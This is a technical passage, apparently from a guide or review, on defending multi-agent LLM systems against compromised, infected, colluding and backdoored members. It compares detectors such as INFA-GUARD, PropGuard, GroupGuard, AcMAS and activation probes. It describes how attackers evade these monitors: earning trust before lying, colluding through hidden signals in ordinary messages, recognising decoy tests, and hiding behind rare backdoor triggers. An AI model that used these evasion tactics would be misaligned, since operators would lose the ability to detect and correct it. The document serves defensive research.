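| OpenEvoShield | Normal and attacked examples, then correct labels after each round | About 18 hours on four A100 GPUs for the 100-round test | Misses about four in ten new attacks and depends on prompt, correct labels |

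The company could first run the untrained similarity score on 200 clean conversations without acting on the results. If honest members sounded equally alike, each of the four would have the highest score about 50 times. If D has the highest score 150 times because it writes code, the company needs a separate standard for D before it lets any detector remove members. It should also read the conversations in which only the highest-scoring member had the right answer, because automatic removal would do the most harm in those cases.

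## Deciding who is at fault

After round two of the contract example, C and D both answer "30 days," and a detector that compares replies can give them similar scores. The company's response should depend on why each gave that answer. If D is compromised, the company should remove its influence. If C only relied on D's answer, the company should correct C. If D misread the contract, the company would lose a useful member by removing it, and the same wording may later cause another member to make the same mistake.

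### What the order of messages shows

D answered 30 in round one, before it had received any messages, and by round two it had received only C's "90," so no other member can have given it the figure. C changed its answer to 30 only after reading D's reply. The false claim therefore started with D, and D's message is the only recorded way it could have reached C.

A log of round two alone would not show this, because C and D send each other the same answer. Recording the round is also not enough when members reply in turn, so each message needs a sequence number.

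The order of messages shows where a claim entered the conversation, but not why. Four findings are possible, and each needs a different check.

| Finding | Typical trace | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised | The false claim starts with the member or with its prompt, memory or tools | Look for an injected instruction, a poisoned record or errors that keep favoring the same outcome |
| Infected | The member had the right answer, received the false one and then repeated it | Rerun its reply without the message |
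| Mistaken | The false claim starts with the member, and nothing in its inputs was altered | Show it the clause in a fresh conversation and ask again |
| Sound | The member disagrees with the others | Open the contract and see whether the amendment exists |

The third check is the weakest, because a compromised member can also accept a correction when challenged and lie again later.

### INFA-GUARD: separate scores for attackers and infected members

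INFA-GUARD (Zhou et al.), which introduced the definition of an infected member, builds on G-Safeguard's graph network. It gives each member two scores, one for being an attacker and one for being infected.

To tell the two apart, it describes each member by its latest reply, the change from its previous reply, and the average of all its replies. With the same invented embeddings as before, (4, 3) for "90" and (3, 4) for "30," C and D look like this after round two.

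| Member | Latest reply | Change | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | (3, 4) | (−1, 1) | (3.5, 3.5) |
| D | (3, 4) | (0, 0) | (3, 4) |

The latest replies from C and D are identical, but only C has changed its answer. The network also uses different layers for early and late rounds, because the signs of infection change as a conversation goes on.

INFA-GUARD then uses the topology. An infected member must have caught the false claim from someone, so one of its neighbors should be an attacker or infected. If $P_i^{\mathrm{atk}}$ and $P_i^{\mathrm{inf}}$ are member $i$'s two scores, training adds a penalty of

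$$P_i^{\mathrm{inf}}\left(1-\max_j P_j^{\mathrm{atk}}\right)^2\left(1-\max_j P_j^{\mathrm{inf}}\right)^2,$$

where $j$ runs over the member's neighbors. Suppose C has an infection score of 0.8, D has an attack score of 0.9, and neither of C's neighbors has an infection score above 0.1. The penalty is 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.81, or about 0.006. If A had the same infection score of 0.8 and its only neighbor, B, had scores of 0.05 and 0.1, the penalty would be 0.58. The network learns not to call a member infected when nobody nearby could have infected it.

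In use, INFA-GUARD also smooths each infection score over time, giving the newest value a weight of 0.3. If a member looks infected but has no flagged neighbor, the system clears that member if the member is more than two steps from any known attacker and its smoothed score has risen by less than 0.05. Otherwise, the system flags the most suspicious neighbor as the missed source. If C's infection score jumps from 0.1 to 0.8, the smoothed score rises from 0.1 to 0.31, so the system flags B or D.

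This rule helps when D has escaped detection, but it can also produce a false accusation. If C reread the contract, misunderstood a clause and changed its answer on its own, the rule would still flag one of C's neighbors. Zhou and colleagues prove that every infected member has a malicious or infected neighbor, but their proof assumes that a change from a right answer to a wrong one always comes from a neighbor. The system has no separate class for honest error, so it counts a member that was wrong from the start as benign.

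### How INFA-GUARD repairs the system

INFA-GUARD replaces a flagged attacker with a copy of the member that has the lowest attack score, duplicating that member's model, role, memory and tools. It keeps an infected member but has a language model rewrite its reply. In the example, a copy of A might take D's place, and C's "30" would become "90" before B read it. INFA-GUARD leaves all the channels open, whereas G-Safeguard cuts the flagged member's outgoing channels.

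Replacing D with a copy of A adds no new information and makes A's answer count twice in a vote. If D was the member that could calculate dates, the system also loses that skill. The replacement does the most harm when the detector has flagged an honest member that disagreed with the others.

The table shows the attack success rate, in percent, after three rounds in randomly connected groups.

| Attack | Model | No defense | G-Safeguard | INFA-GUARD |
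|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt (CSQA) | GPT-4o-mini | 59.3 | 31.7 | 23.3 |
| Tool | GPT-4o-mini | 67.5 | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| Memory | GPT-4o-mini | 38.3 | 18.0 | 6.1 |
| Prompt (CSQA) | Qwen3-235B | 79.3 | 26.3 | 13.4 |
| Tool | Qwen3-235B | 14.3 | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| Memory | Qwen3-235B | 44.0 | 13.3 | 8.7 |

INFA-GUARD did better than G-Safeguard in every row. AgentSafe, which restricts what members may send and store, beat INFA-GUARD against tool attacks on Qwen3-235B, cutting them to 0.3%, contrary to the paper's claim that INFA-GUARD was the best defense everywhere. Without retraining, INFA-GUARD lowered the attack rate from 20.9% to 9.1% in groups of 20 and from 17.3% to 9.2% in groups of 50.

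Part of the advantage over G-Safeguard may come from the model that rewrites the replies. GPT-4o did the rewriting, with instructions to give the correct answer as well as remove malicious content. In groups of GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model was therefore answering some of the questions, which was help that G-Safeguard did not have. A fairer test would have the stronger model rewrite the same number of randomly chosen replies.

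The two reported measures are the share of members giving bad answers and the share of tasks on which the majority was right. Neither shows how often INFA-GUARD correctly distinguished attackers from infected members. A system that mistook each for the other, and so rewrote the attacker's reply and replaced the infected member, could score just as well.

### PropGuard: following the claim back to its source

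*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the point at which harm entered the conversation. Like GUARDIAN, it uses a graph with a separate node for each member in each round. Edges run from each node to the same member's next reply and to the members that use its message in the next round.

PropGuard keeps two versions of this graph. One contains only the replies, and a graph network uses it to give every node a quick risk score. The other also contains the messages received, the memory and the tool outputs. A small language model called the inspector explores this fuller graph, starting from the three nodes with the highest scores. At each step, it reads the evidence around the nodes collected so far, then adds a neighboring node or stops. Yan and colleagues trained the inspector by reinforcement learning on simulated attacks, with a reward for matching the true path of the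 attack and a penalty for every node it added.

A second model then judges whether each collected node is harmful and whether the harm came from a message, a tool, memory or the member itself. The sources are the harmful nodes that no other harmful node leads to. In the contract example, the harmful nodes after round two are D's replies in rounds one and two (D1 and D2) and C's reply in round two (C2). Edges lead from D1 to both D2 and C2, and no harmful node leads to D1, so D1 is the source.

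PropGuard repairs the source and reruns everything that depended on it. If D1 relied on a forged document, for example, the system regenerates the tool's output. After three rounds, D1 could have affected C2, D2, B3, C3 and D3, so PropGuard reruns those five replies and keeps the other three from rounds two and three.

A mistake by the second model can put the blame on the wrong member. If it judges D1 harmless, the only nodes still marked harmful are C2 and D2, and neither has a harmful predecessor. C is then labelled a source, although it only repeated D's message. The category "itself" is also broad, since it can cover a member that invents an amendment on an attacker's orders and one that does so by accident.

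The results below are attack success rates, in percent, for groups of GPT-4o-mini in a random topology.

| Attack | No defense | G-Safeguard | INFA-GUARD | PropGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt (CSQA) | 44.7 | 27.3 | 28.7 | 18.3 |
| Tool | 48.3 | 25.3 | 17.7 | 7.3 |
| Memory | 45.7 | 18.3 | 12.3 | 7.7 |

PropGuard had the lowest rate in all three cases. Its inspector had trained only on random topologies, but the system also did well in chains, trees and stars. INFA-GUARD's tool attack rate was 17.7%, compared with 2.1% in its own paper, although Yan and colleagues followed the same protocol. The undefended rates also differ, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable, but a builder should not expect a rate as low as 2.1%.

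When PropGuard ran without its graph of messages, memory and tool outputs, the attack success rate rose from 7.3% to 23.0% for tool attacks and from 7.7% to 25.7% for memory attacks. The rates were 24.0% and 27.3% when it skipped the exploration and simply took the nodes with the highest risk scores, so high scores alone were a poor guide to the source of an attack.

In one of the paper's cases, a memory attack, the three riskiest nodes all belonged to honest members that the attackers had influenced. The inspector traced the messages back and found every real attacker, but the final list of sources also included one honest member. Regenerating that member's reply did little harm, and the group reached the right answer. Permanently excluding the member would have been a worse error.

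PropGuard needs more preparation than a similarity score does. Training its inspector took about ten hours on eight H100 GPUs. The training also required simulated attacks with a known path, which is much harder to label in a real conversation.

### Votes, judges and reward models

A company can also ask someone to judge the members directly. Yang and colleagues compared three ways of doing this in the second half of *Among Us*, using their two most damaging kinds of malicious model. They tested two routers and two text-level methods on five datasets.

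The first approach uses no outside supervisor. In debate and feedback, the models vote on which members look suspicious before they start working together. One router instead chooses at random between its two top-ranked models, and the other switches to its second choice when it is not confident in the first. The second approach uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as an LLM judge, and the third uses a reward model, which is trained to score how good a response is. Both approaches score the members' initial answers and disable the lowest-scoring members.

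The three approaches recovered 95.31% of the original performance on average. On the safety dataset CocoNot, the average was about 89.2% and the worst case was about 75%.

"Recovered" means the score after mitigation divided by the score of the honest system. In the worst case for the reward model, the graph router scored 0.460 after mitigation and 0.613 with only honest models, which gives 75%. A system with no mitigation also keeps part of its score, so the 95.31% figure does not measure how much of the damage the defenses repaired. The table gives simple averages of the published results, counting any score above the honest system's as 100%.

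| Approach | Debate and feedback | Routers |
|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 91% | 76% |
| No supervisor | 98% | 88% |
| LLM judge | 98% | 97% |
| Reward model | 98% | 96% |

By the same calculation, the systems without defenses kept about 84% overall and 62% on CocoNot, so the defenses repaired most of the damage, but less than 95% of it.

Yang and colleagues conclude that supervisors work better than the members themselves, and report an advantage of 4.5%. The table suggests that this advantage comes from the routers, where the members never vote. Where members did vote, they performed about as well as either judge.

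Voting before the discussion probably helps, because D's answer still differs from those of A, B and C. After round two, C agrees with D, so a vote between "90" and "30" is tied. Like other majority methods, however, early voting can reject a lone member that is right.

One of the malicious models was also probably easier for the reward model to detect, because Yang and colleagues appear to have trained it using the reversed scores of the same Skywork model that served as the judge. It had therefore learned to give answers the judge would dislike. The other malicious model, the steered one, could hardly answer anything. D resembles neither, since its reply is fluent and cites an amendment. A judge without the contract might well prefer D's reply to B's bare "90 days."

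General safety filters are another kind of judge. In the PropGuard tests, LlamaGuard lowered the success rate of tool attacks only from 48.3% to 46.3%. Qwen3Guard, a newer filter, lowered it to 19.7%.

### When the lowest scorer is honest

A rule that disables the lowest-scoring model measures the quality of an answer, not the intent behind it. It also disables a model even when none is malicious. If four honest models work together on 1,000 questions and the rule is applied after each one, it will disable an honest model 1,000 times.

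Disabling honest models along with malicious ones may not lower the score. In the feedback system, the honest models scored 0.643 on HumanEval. With a malicious model present and an LLM judge disabling the lowest scorers, the system scored 0.879, probably because the judge also removed weak honest answers. Yang and colleagues do not report how the rule performs when every model is honest, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from stopping the malicious model and how much from filtering out weak answers.

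In other cases, the rule made results worse. With the reversed-reward model in the feedback system, the CocoNot score was 0.254 without mitigation and between 0.232 and 0.242 with the three approaches. In debate, the GSM8k score fell from 0.726 to about 0.69 or 0.70.

The company should therefore run the rule on its honest system first. If that system scores 81% without the rule and 84% with it, only improvement beyond 84% under attack counts as a benefit of detection.

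### SentinelNet and running credit

One bad answer is weak evidence about a member, so it makes sense to keep a record. Feng and Pan (2025), in *SentinelNet*, describe a "credit-based" system in which members carry their own detectors. Each detector is a small language model that gives a higher score to an accurate, constructive reply than to a misleading one. For a pair of replies, the main training loss is

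$$-\log \sigma\left(R(\text{good reply}) - R(\text{bad reply})\right),$$

where $R$ is the detector's score and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. If the scores are 2 and 0, the loss is 0.13. If the detector reverses them, the loss is 2.13.

In each round, the detector scores every reply, blacklists the $k$ lowest-scoring members, and ignores them for the rest of the debate. Each score rates a member's latest reply in the context of the debate so far, and the system carries only the blacklist from one round to the next, not the scores. A member with a good record can therefore be blacklisted for a single low-scoring reply, and it stays blacklisted even if its later answers improve. Even when every member is honest, the detector blacklists at least $k$ of them.

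Feng and Pan tested groups of five honest members and three attackers. Detection accuracy ranged from 85.9% to 92.1% across six datasets, which does not match the abstract's "near-perfect detection." The detectors missed 9–14% of attackers and flagged 8–13% of honest members. If each honest member had a 10% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, a group with five honest members would lose at least one in 41% of debates. The checks added about 5% to the running time.

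Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, do keep a running score. Each member starts at, for example, 0.5. After each question, its credit changes according to

$$\mathrm{credit}_t = \mathrm{credit}_{t-1}\,(1 + \eta\, c_t\, r_t),$$

where $r_t$ runs from −1 for a misleading joint answer to 1 for a good one, $c_t$ is the member's contribution to that answer, and $\eta$ controls the speed of change. The system uses the credits to weight the members' next answers.

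If the members don't communicate, the system can calculate each member's contribution as a Shapley value, which is the average change in the result when that member joins each possible subgroup. Otherwise, an LLM judge estimates the contributions from the conversation. In a test with three adversaries and two honest members, credit raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K from 65% to 75.5%. It also helped in nearly all the other settings, but accuracy fell by 7 points in one.

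This credit measures how much a member contributed to good and bad results. C would lose credit for repeating D's answer, even though C was deceived. The method also requires knowing that the joint answer was wrong, which may take months in the contract case.

### An attacker that earns trust first

Suppose D answers honestly on 20 questions before it attacks. With $\eta$ at 0.1, a contribution of 0.25 and a reward of 1, its credit grows by 2.5% each time and reaches 0.82. It then starts giving false answers, with a contribution of 0.5 and a reward of −1, so its credit falls by 5% each time. D can cause ten wrong answers before its credit drops below where it started.

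Abedini and colleagues tested this kind of attacker against a defense that learns which agents to trust during a warm-up period. When they froze the trust scores afterward, an attacker that had answered correctly during the warm-up defeated the defense on every model. Occasionally updating the scores after the warm-up largely restored the protection.

Fast updates work well against an obvious change in behavior. In *DART* (2026), 19 honest agents worked with three malicious ones that behaved normally until round 30. The system quarantined one of them in round 32, but that agent was conspicuous because it corrupted every task after it stopped behaving normally. An attacker that lies only on the most valuable question may need to succeed just once.

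A good record on one subject can also hide a lack of evidence on another. D might earn trust on payment terms and use it to lie about notice periods. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) studies reputation systems in which trust earned in one skill carries over to others. Blocking this transfer until an agent had completed at least one task in the new skill cut the attacker's benefit from 0.9357 to 0. The attacker can still do some honest work in the new skill first, but this makes the attack take more effort.

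*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assesses each member using both its record and evidence from the current question. The system measures how well the member's answer agrees with the others, has a small model check its content, and looks for signs of manipulation. A trusted member can therefore lose influence at once. Suspected members go through a cooldown but can recover. Under seven kinds of attack, including one in which agents earn trust first, average accuracy on competition math was 61.95%, compared with 54.37% for the best alternative. MiniRep was also 7.5 points better without an attack, so much of that difference may come from better aggregation in general.

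### A decision rule for the company

The company can treat the detector's score as a reason to investigate. Suppose a detector catches 90% of compromised members and flags 10% of honest ones, and one member in 100 is compromised. Among 10,000 members, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 990, so a flagged member has about an 8% chance of being compromised.

If no tool returned the amendment that D cites, and this is five times as likely for a compromised member as for an honest one, the chance that D is compromised rises to about 31%. If the company then finds an instruction in D's memory to promote short notice periods, which might be 100 times as likely for a compromised member, the chance rises to about 98%. The factors of 5 and 100 are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent.

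How certain the company needs to be depends on what it plans to do. Let $a$ be the cost of acting against an honest member and $b$ the cost of failing to act against a compromised one. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of compromise is above

$$\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

Wrongly leaving a member out of one answer does little harm. If missing an attack would be nine times as harmful, the threshold is 10%. Wrongful permanent removal does more harm, and the company can keep the member suspended while it investigates. If wrongful removal would be nine times as harmful as a longer suspension, the threshold is 90%. On the evidence above, the company would suspend D after checking the tool log and remove it only after finding the instruction.

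A suspended member should get a second examination. The company would ask D the question again in a fresh conversation with the contract attached, and give the evidence to a second judge that has not seen the first verdict. The suspension should expire unless someone renews it for a stated reason. If D is the only member claiming that an amendment exists, someone must look for it before the verdict becomes final.

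The company should also write down its reasons. A record for this case might read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | "30 days, under the amendment"; the contract says 90 and no amendment exists |
| Origin | D, round one, before it received any message |
| Spread | D to C; C changed from 90 to 30 in round two |
| Test of influence | Without D's message, C answered 90 in 19 of 20 reruns; with it, in 4 of 20 |
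| Other explanations | No tool returned the amendment; D's memory not yet checked |
| Finding | C infected; D either compromised or mistaken |
| Action | Correct C; suspend D for seven days |
| Review | A second judge examines D's memory and its last 50 answers |

Experiments support some parts of this procedure better than others.

| Part of the rule | Experimental support |
|---|---|
| Tracing a claim back through earlier rounds | Good in simulation: PropGuard did much better than a version that acted on the highest scores |
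| Checking memory and tool outputs | Good in simulation: PropGuard did much worse without them |
| Treating infected members as well as attackers | Good in simulation, although INFA-GUARD's stronger rewriting model may explain part of the gain |
| Updating trust after a good start | Moderate: Abedini and colleagues tested it directly, and MiniRep as part of a larger system |
| Telling a compromised member from a mistaken one | None of the experiments above measured this |
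| The two thresholds | They follow from the costs and probabilities, which the company must estimate |
| A second examination and written reasons | No direct test in this work |

The company can run its own test of whether a reviewer can tell a compromised member from a mistaken one. It would give D a malicious prompt in half of the trial runs, and give an honest D a contract with a confusing clause in the other half. A reviewer who does not know which runs are which would then read the logs and decide whether D was compromised or mistaken in each. If the reviewer is right only about half the time, the company should not permanently remove a member based on that judgment.

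## Finding members that collude or look normal

Suppose the company adds a fifth member, E, and the same attacker controls D and E. D answers 30 days, and E replies that it has found the same amendment. D is no longer alone in its answer, and an honest member that doubts D must now also weigh E's apparent confirmation. Most members are still honest, but BlindGuard's score for D falls because E's reply resembles D's.

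### Who supports whom

*GroupGuard* (Tao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three patterns of collusion. In false consensus, the colluders endorse one another and question anyone who disagrees. In targeted suppression, they keep questioning one honest member until the others stop listening to it. In group exclusion, they support one another and question everyone else, regardless of what is said.

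The researchers tested these patterns in groups of five models, two of them attackers, using 100 questions from each of five datasets. With DeepSeek-V3.1, a colluding pair misled the group on 43–46% of questions, compared with 28–32% for two attackers acting separately. Collusion had a less consistent advantage with Qwen3-235B, where two separate attackers stating false facts succeeded 47.4% of the time and a colluding pair using targeted suppression succeeded 47.8% of the time.

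GroupGuard looks for collusion in how members treat one another. An auditor agent labels each message as support, a question or plain information, and builds a graph with these labels on its edges. An algorithm then finds sets of members that support one another closely. For such a set $C$ in a group of $N$, the auditor computes loyalty and aggression:

$$L(C)=\frac{\sum_{i,j\in C} w^{+}_{ij}}{|C|(|C|-1)},\qquad A(C)=\frac{\sum_{i\in C,\,j\notin C} w^{-}_{ij}}{|C|\,(N-|C|)}.$$

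Here $w^{+}_{ij}$ is how strongly member $i$ supports $j$, and $w^{-}_{ij}$ is how strongly it questions $j$. The false-consensus score is the average of $L$ and $A$. The group-exclusion score replaces $A$ with the share of outsiders that the set has questioned at all.

Suppose we measure strength in messages per round. D and E endorse each other once a round, so their loyalty is 2/2 = 1. D also questions A, B and C once each, while E questions nobody, so their aggression is 3/6 = 0.5. Their false-consensus score is 0.75, and their group-exclusion score is 1.

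But the honest members, A, B and C, also agree with one another. If each endorses the other two and questions both D and E, their loyalty and aggression are each 6/6 = 1, and both of their scores are also 1. The honest members then look at least as suspicious as the colluders. The graph can show that the group has split into factions, but not which faction is lying.

The experimental results are consistent with this arithmetic. The graph alone had a detection accuracy of 63.4% against false consensus. If accuracy counts all five members, a detector that never flagged anyone would score 60%.

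To detect targeted suppression, the auditor looks for a member that receives unusually heavy questioning, mostly from a few sources, while its share of supportive messages falls. The published settings don't suit groups of five. Questioning counts as unusually heavy if it is more than two standard deviations above the average, which is impossible for any of five numbers. The auditor measures concentration by the entropy $-\sum p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is attacker $i$'s share of the questioning, and requires a value below 0.6. With natural logarithms, a lone critic meets this requirement with an entropy of 0, but two colluders who question the victim equally often have an entropy of 0.69 and go undetected. Tao and colleagues still report average accuracies of 71–85% against this attack, so their program probably differs from the description.

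### Decoy questions

GroupGuard next gives the suspects multiple-choice questions about workplace conflict. One asks how the member would react if a colleague found a missing check in its code. The answers range from fixing the code to recruiting supporters against the reviewer, and they score from 0.1 to 1. The best decoy $q$ has the largest gap between malicious and honest members:

$$f(q)=\mathbb{E}[\text{score of malicious members}]-\mathbb{E}[\text{score of honest members}].$$

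A language model writes candidate questions, and Bayesian optimization, a search method that uses earlier results to choose what to try next, looks for those with the largest gap between the average scores of malicious and honest members. If malicious members average 0.8 on a question and honest ones 0.2, the gap is 0.6. One time in ten, the language model writes new candidates based on the best ones so far. Once a member fails the decoys, GroupGuard permanently removes its outgoing edges.

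Adding the decoys raised accuracy against false consensus from 63.4% to 83.2%. Choosing the decoys requires simulated members already known to be honest or malicious, although Tao and colleagues call the method "training-free."

The decoys are also well suited to the attackers used in the experiment. Those attackers had instructions to band together against other members, and the decoy questions are about exactly that behavior. If D's only instruction were to shorten notice periods, it could answer every question about office politics as an honest member would, and it might also recognize the test.

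The table gives detection accuracy in percent, averaged over the three attack patterns and three language models. AutoDefense uses several agents to analyze the intention behind a reply. MultiArith and SVAMP contain arithmetic word problems.

| Dataset | AutoDefense | G-Safeguard | GroupGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.0 | 79.1 | 77.4 |
| GSM8K | 70.5 | 78.1 | 80.0 |
| MultiArith | 67.3 | 79.9 | 80.2 |
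| HumanEval | 69.4 | 79.2 | 81.9 |
| SVAMP | 69.1 | 78.1 | 79.7 |

GroupGuard outperforms G-Safeguard by about one point on average. Its practical advantage is that the company would not need labelled conversations to train a graph network.

It still flags many honest members. The published precision and recall imply a rate of 7% to 20%, depending on the attack and dataset, with an average of about 13%. If these errors were independent, a third of the groups would permanently lose at least one of their three honest members.

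Detection varied little across four topologies. These figures are averages over the three attacks and five datasets.

| Topology | Attack success without a defense | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 55.7% | 84.7% |
| Layered | 44.3% | 86.8% |
| Star | 46.0% | 86.5% |
| Mesh | 45.4% | 86.1% |

The fully connected group seems the most vulnerable, but the paper's main results for the same model and topology average only 44.3%, so the table is better evidence that detection carries over between topologies than that one topology is riskier. GroupGuard also worked in larger groups, raising accuracy under attack from 53–58% to 83–88% in groups of 20.

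### Collusion that the transcript does not show

D and E could collude without ever endorsing each other, by agreeing on a plan through a private channel or hiding signals in ordinary remarks. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) looks for such plans in the members' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads and writes.

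The researchers first ran committees of four agents that voted on questions in 17 fields, such as medicine and finance. In half the runs, some of the agents had privately agreed to steer the vote. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that finds a direction $d$ in the agents' activations that separates colluders from honest agents. An agent with activations $z_j$ gets the score $s_j = z_j \cdot d$.

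A monitor must combine the agents' scores into one verdict on the group. The simplest rule takes the highest score. Deception Split instead subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. Suppose the scores are 2.1, 1.9, 0.2 and −0.2. The highest is 2.1 and the split is 2.0, so both rules raise suspicion. If a tense subject raises all four scores to 2.0, the highest score is still 2.0, but the split is 0. The split therefore ignores changes that affect every agent, but using it requires knowing how many members collude.

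A third rule ignores the probe's direction and measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another. The other two each train a classifier, one on summary statistics of the scores and one on the activations. No rule was best for every model and task. Rose and colleagues expected this, because the best rule depends on how many agents collude and how strongly collusion affects each one.

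For all four open models tested, the probes reached an AUROC of 1.00 on committees like those in training. Although the probes had trained only on committees, the best rule for each model also reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on a card game in which one agent hid the card count in table talk and another used it to place bets. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and examples from the committees, caught 11 of 20 colluding games.

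Results were much weaker on six other kinds of task, including sabotaged code reviews and slanted news. With Llama 3.1 70B, the best rule caught only 38% of colluding groups at a false-alarm rate of 1%. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) reran the published code and found that the best AUROC for each released model was 0.79–0.85 on these tasks, which corresponds to catching 17–23% of colluding groups.

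Even the 1% is uncertain, because these tasks had at most 36 honest runs. One false alarm in 36 runs is 2.8%, so "1%" in practice means no false alarms. Zero false alarms in 36 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%.

The probes may also have learned to recognize instructions to collude. Rose and colleagues therefore tested them in a setting without such instructions. Two agents had to review each other's work, but a bug cut their messages too short for either to check it. At least one agent behaved collusively in 229 of 480 rounds, and only two of those rounds contained stated reasoning about coordination. Three of the five rules performed at chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.73. Rose and colleagues note that some agents may have just shown poor judgment, in which case there was no collusion for the probes to find.

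Since one conversation gives weak evidence, they propose combining several. For each conversation, the monitor computes a p-value: the probability of a score at least this suspicious if nobody is colluding. It converts the p-value into a factor,

$$F(p)=\frac{1-p+p\ln p}{p(\ln p)^2},$$

and multiplies the factors together. A p-value of 0.01 gives a factor of 4.45, and a p-value of 0.5 gives 0.64, so ordinary conversations reduce the total. After four conversations at 0.01, the product is about 392. If the company raises an alarm at 100, the chance of ever raising a false one is at most 1%, however long it watches. That guarantee requires accurate p-values, which the company must calibrate on many honest conversations. Rose and colleagues leave large-scale testing of this method to future work.

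In other cited work, agents knew about the monitoring. The probes still mostly ranked colluders above honest agents, but a fixed threshold could miss many more colluders.

### Harmful replies that read like ordinary ones

A malicious member acting alone can also write messages that look normal. Xu and colleagues built their detector, AcMAS, for attacks that copy the style and format of normal messages. It uses the activations from the model's last layer at the last token of each reply. A language model computes each token from all the text before it, so these activations reflect the prompt and messages the member received as well as what it wrote.

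From normal runs, AcMAS scales each such vector $h$ to length 1 and averages them to get a reference, $\mu$. The score for a new reply is its cosine distance from the reference:

$$\delta = 1-\cos(h,\mu).$$

The default threshold is 0.12. If B's activations have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the reference, their distance is 0.05 and B passes. If D's similarity is 0.80, the distance is 0.20 and AcMAS flags D, even if D's text is almost identical to B's.

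AcMAS works even when members don't reply in synchronized rounds. In many systems, each member acts whenever it has a task, so B might reply three times before D replies once. A graph detector trained on complete rounds then receives a mix of current and old messages, with some missing. AcMAS compares each reply only with the reference, so the timing of other members' replies doesn't matter. When a system does have rounds, AcMAS updates the reference after each one, giving a weight of 0.3 to the members it has just classified as normal.

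The table averages results over five sets of prompt, tool and memory attacks on groups using gpt-oss-20b, an open model. "Synchronous" means members replied in rounds.

| Detector | F1, synchronous | F1, asynchronous | False alarms, synchronous | False alarms, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcMAS | 0.94 | 0.93 | 5% | 6% |
| G-Safeguard | 0.71 | 0.43 | 23% | 48% |
| BlindGuard | 0.56 | 0.33 | 33% | 55% |

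In synchronous settings, AcMAS scored 0.94 and graph-based detectors scored 0.72, a lead of 0.22. In asynchronous settings, Xu and colleagues report 0.93 against 0.38, a lead of 0.55. This slightly overstates AcMAS's advantage, because 0.38 matches the average of G-Safeguard and BlindGuard. G-Safeguard alone scored about 0.43, which makes the lead 0.50.

As with G-Safeguard, the attackers' instructions may have made the test easier. In the paper's example of a memory attack, the attackers had their own system prompt, with extra context and an instruction to convince the others. AcMAS could have detected that prompt instead of the lie. The company can check this by giving some honest members the same prompt with accurate context.

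AcMAS needed only about 50 normal replies to build a good reference, and detection added just 0.22% to the running time. However, Xu and colleagues set the threshold using labelled attacks, and the reference works only for the kind of task it came from. When they built it from common-sense questions and applied it to tool use, AcMAS flagged every honest member. Adding 200 normal replies from the new task to the original 100 lowered the false-alarm rate to 16%, and adding 300 lowered it to 7%. Starting again would take only 50–100 replies from the new task, so the company should build a new reference when it moves from notice periods to, say, invoices.

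### Repairing a member without removing it

When AcMAS flags a member, it moves the activations toward the reference and has the model write its reply again:

$$\tilde{h}=h+\lambda(\mu-h),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\delta-0.12}{0.35-0.12}.$$

The strength $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. For D, whose distance is 0.20, $\lambda$ is about 0.35, so the activations move about a third of the way.

This helps most when each member has a job that no other member can do. Five specialists worked in sequence on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. The group completed 68% of tasks when G-Safeguard cut off suspects and 96% with AcMAS. A completed task could still have a wrong answer, but the difference in accuracy was similar.

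| HotPotQA condition | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|
| No attack | 62.1% |
| Attack, no defense | 4.4% |
| Attack, G-Safeguard | 35.5% |
| Attack, AcMAS | 61.9% |

The formula alone doesn't seem to explain such a full recovery. At a distance of 0.35 or more, $\lambda$ is 1 and the formula replaces the activations with the average, which also removes information about the question. In one case, an attacker put a false birthplace for J. R. R. Tolkien in an agent's memory, and after the correction the agent gave the right one. An average of normal activations doesn't contain Tolkien's birthplace, so the model probably knew it from training. No model learned the company's notice period from training, so the company should test the repair on facts that appear only in its own documents.

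The main drawback of AcMAS and the collusion probes is that they need the model's activations, so the company must run the model itself or have a supplier that reveals them. A member reached through another company's interface normally returns only text. The supplier could run the detector and report the result, but then the company would have to trust the supplier it is trying to check. Each type of model also needs its own reference, and Xu and colleagues tested only groups in which every member used the same model.

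### Questioning a member behind an interface

A member with a backdoor can be even harder to detect. If D gave false notice periods only for contracts that mention one supplier, its record on all other contracts would be clean.

In *The Adaptive Interrogator*, Khan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a judge agent to search for such behavior through conversation alone. The judge improves its questions with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many candidates, keeps the most successful and varies them to produce the next set. For D, the algorithm might keep a question that names a supplier and gets an unusually evasive answer, then vary the supplier, the clause or the order of the conversation. The aim is to provoke the malicious member without disturbing the honest ones.

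The tests used Llama 2 and 3, Gemma and Mistral models. They covered triggers based on words, sentence structure and meaning, as well as backdoors planted through training on human feedback. Detection reached 100% in some configurations, and Khan and colleagues describe false positives on honest systems as "negligible."

The 100% is a best case, and the company would need to know how small the "negligible" false-alarm rate is. If only one member in 100 has a backdoor, even a 1% rate would make about half of the accusations wrong.

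The search also relies on D's behavior changing as questions get closer to the trigger. If D becomes slightly evasive, for example, the judge can tell which questions to develop. But if the trigger is a random string of eight letters and D behaves perfectly without it, the judge has no reason to prefer one question over another, and there are about 209 billion strings to try. Failing to expose a member is therefore weak evidence that it is safe.

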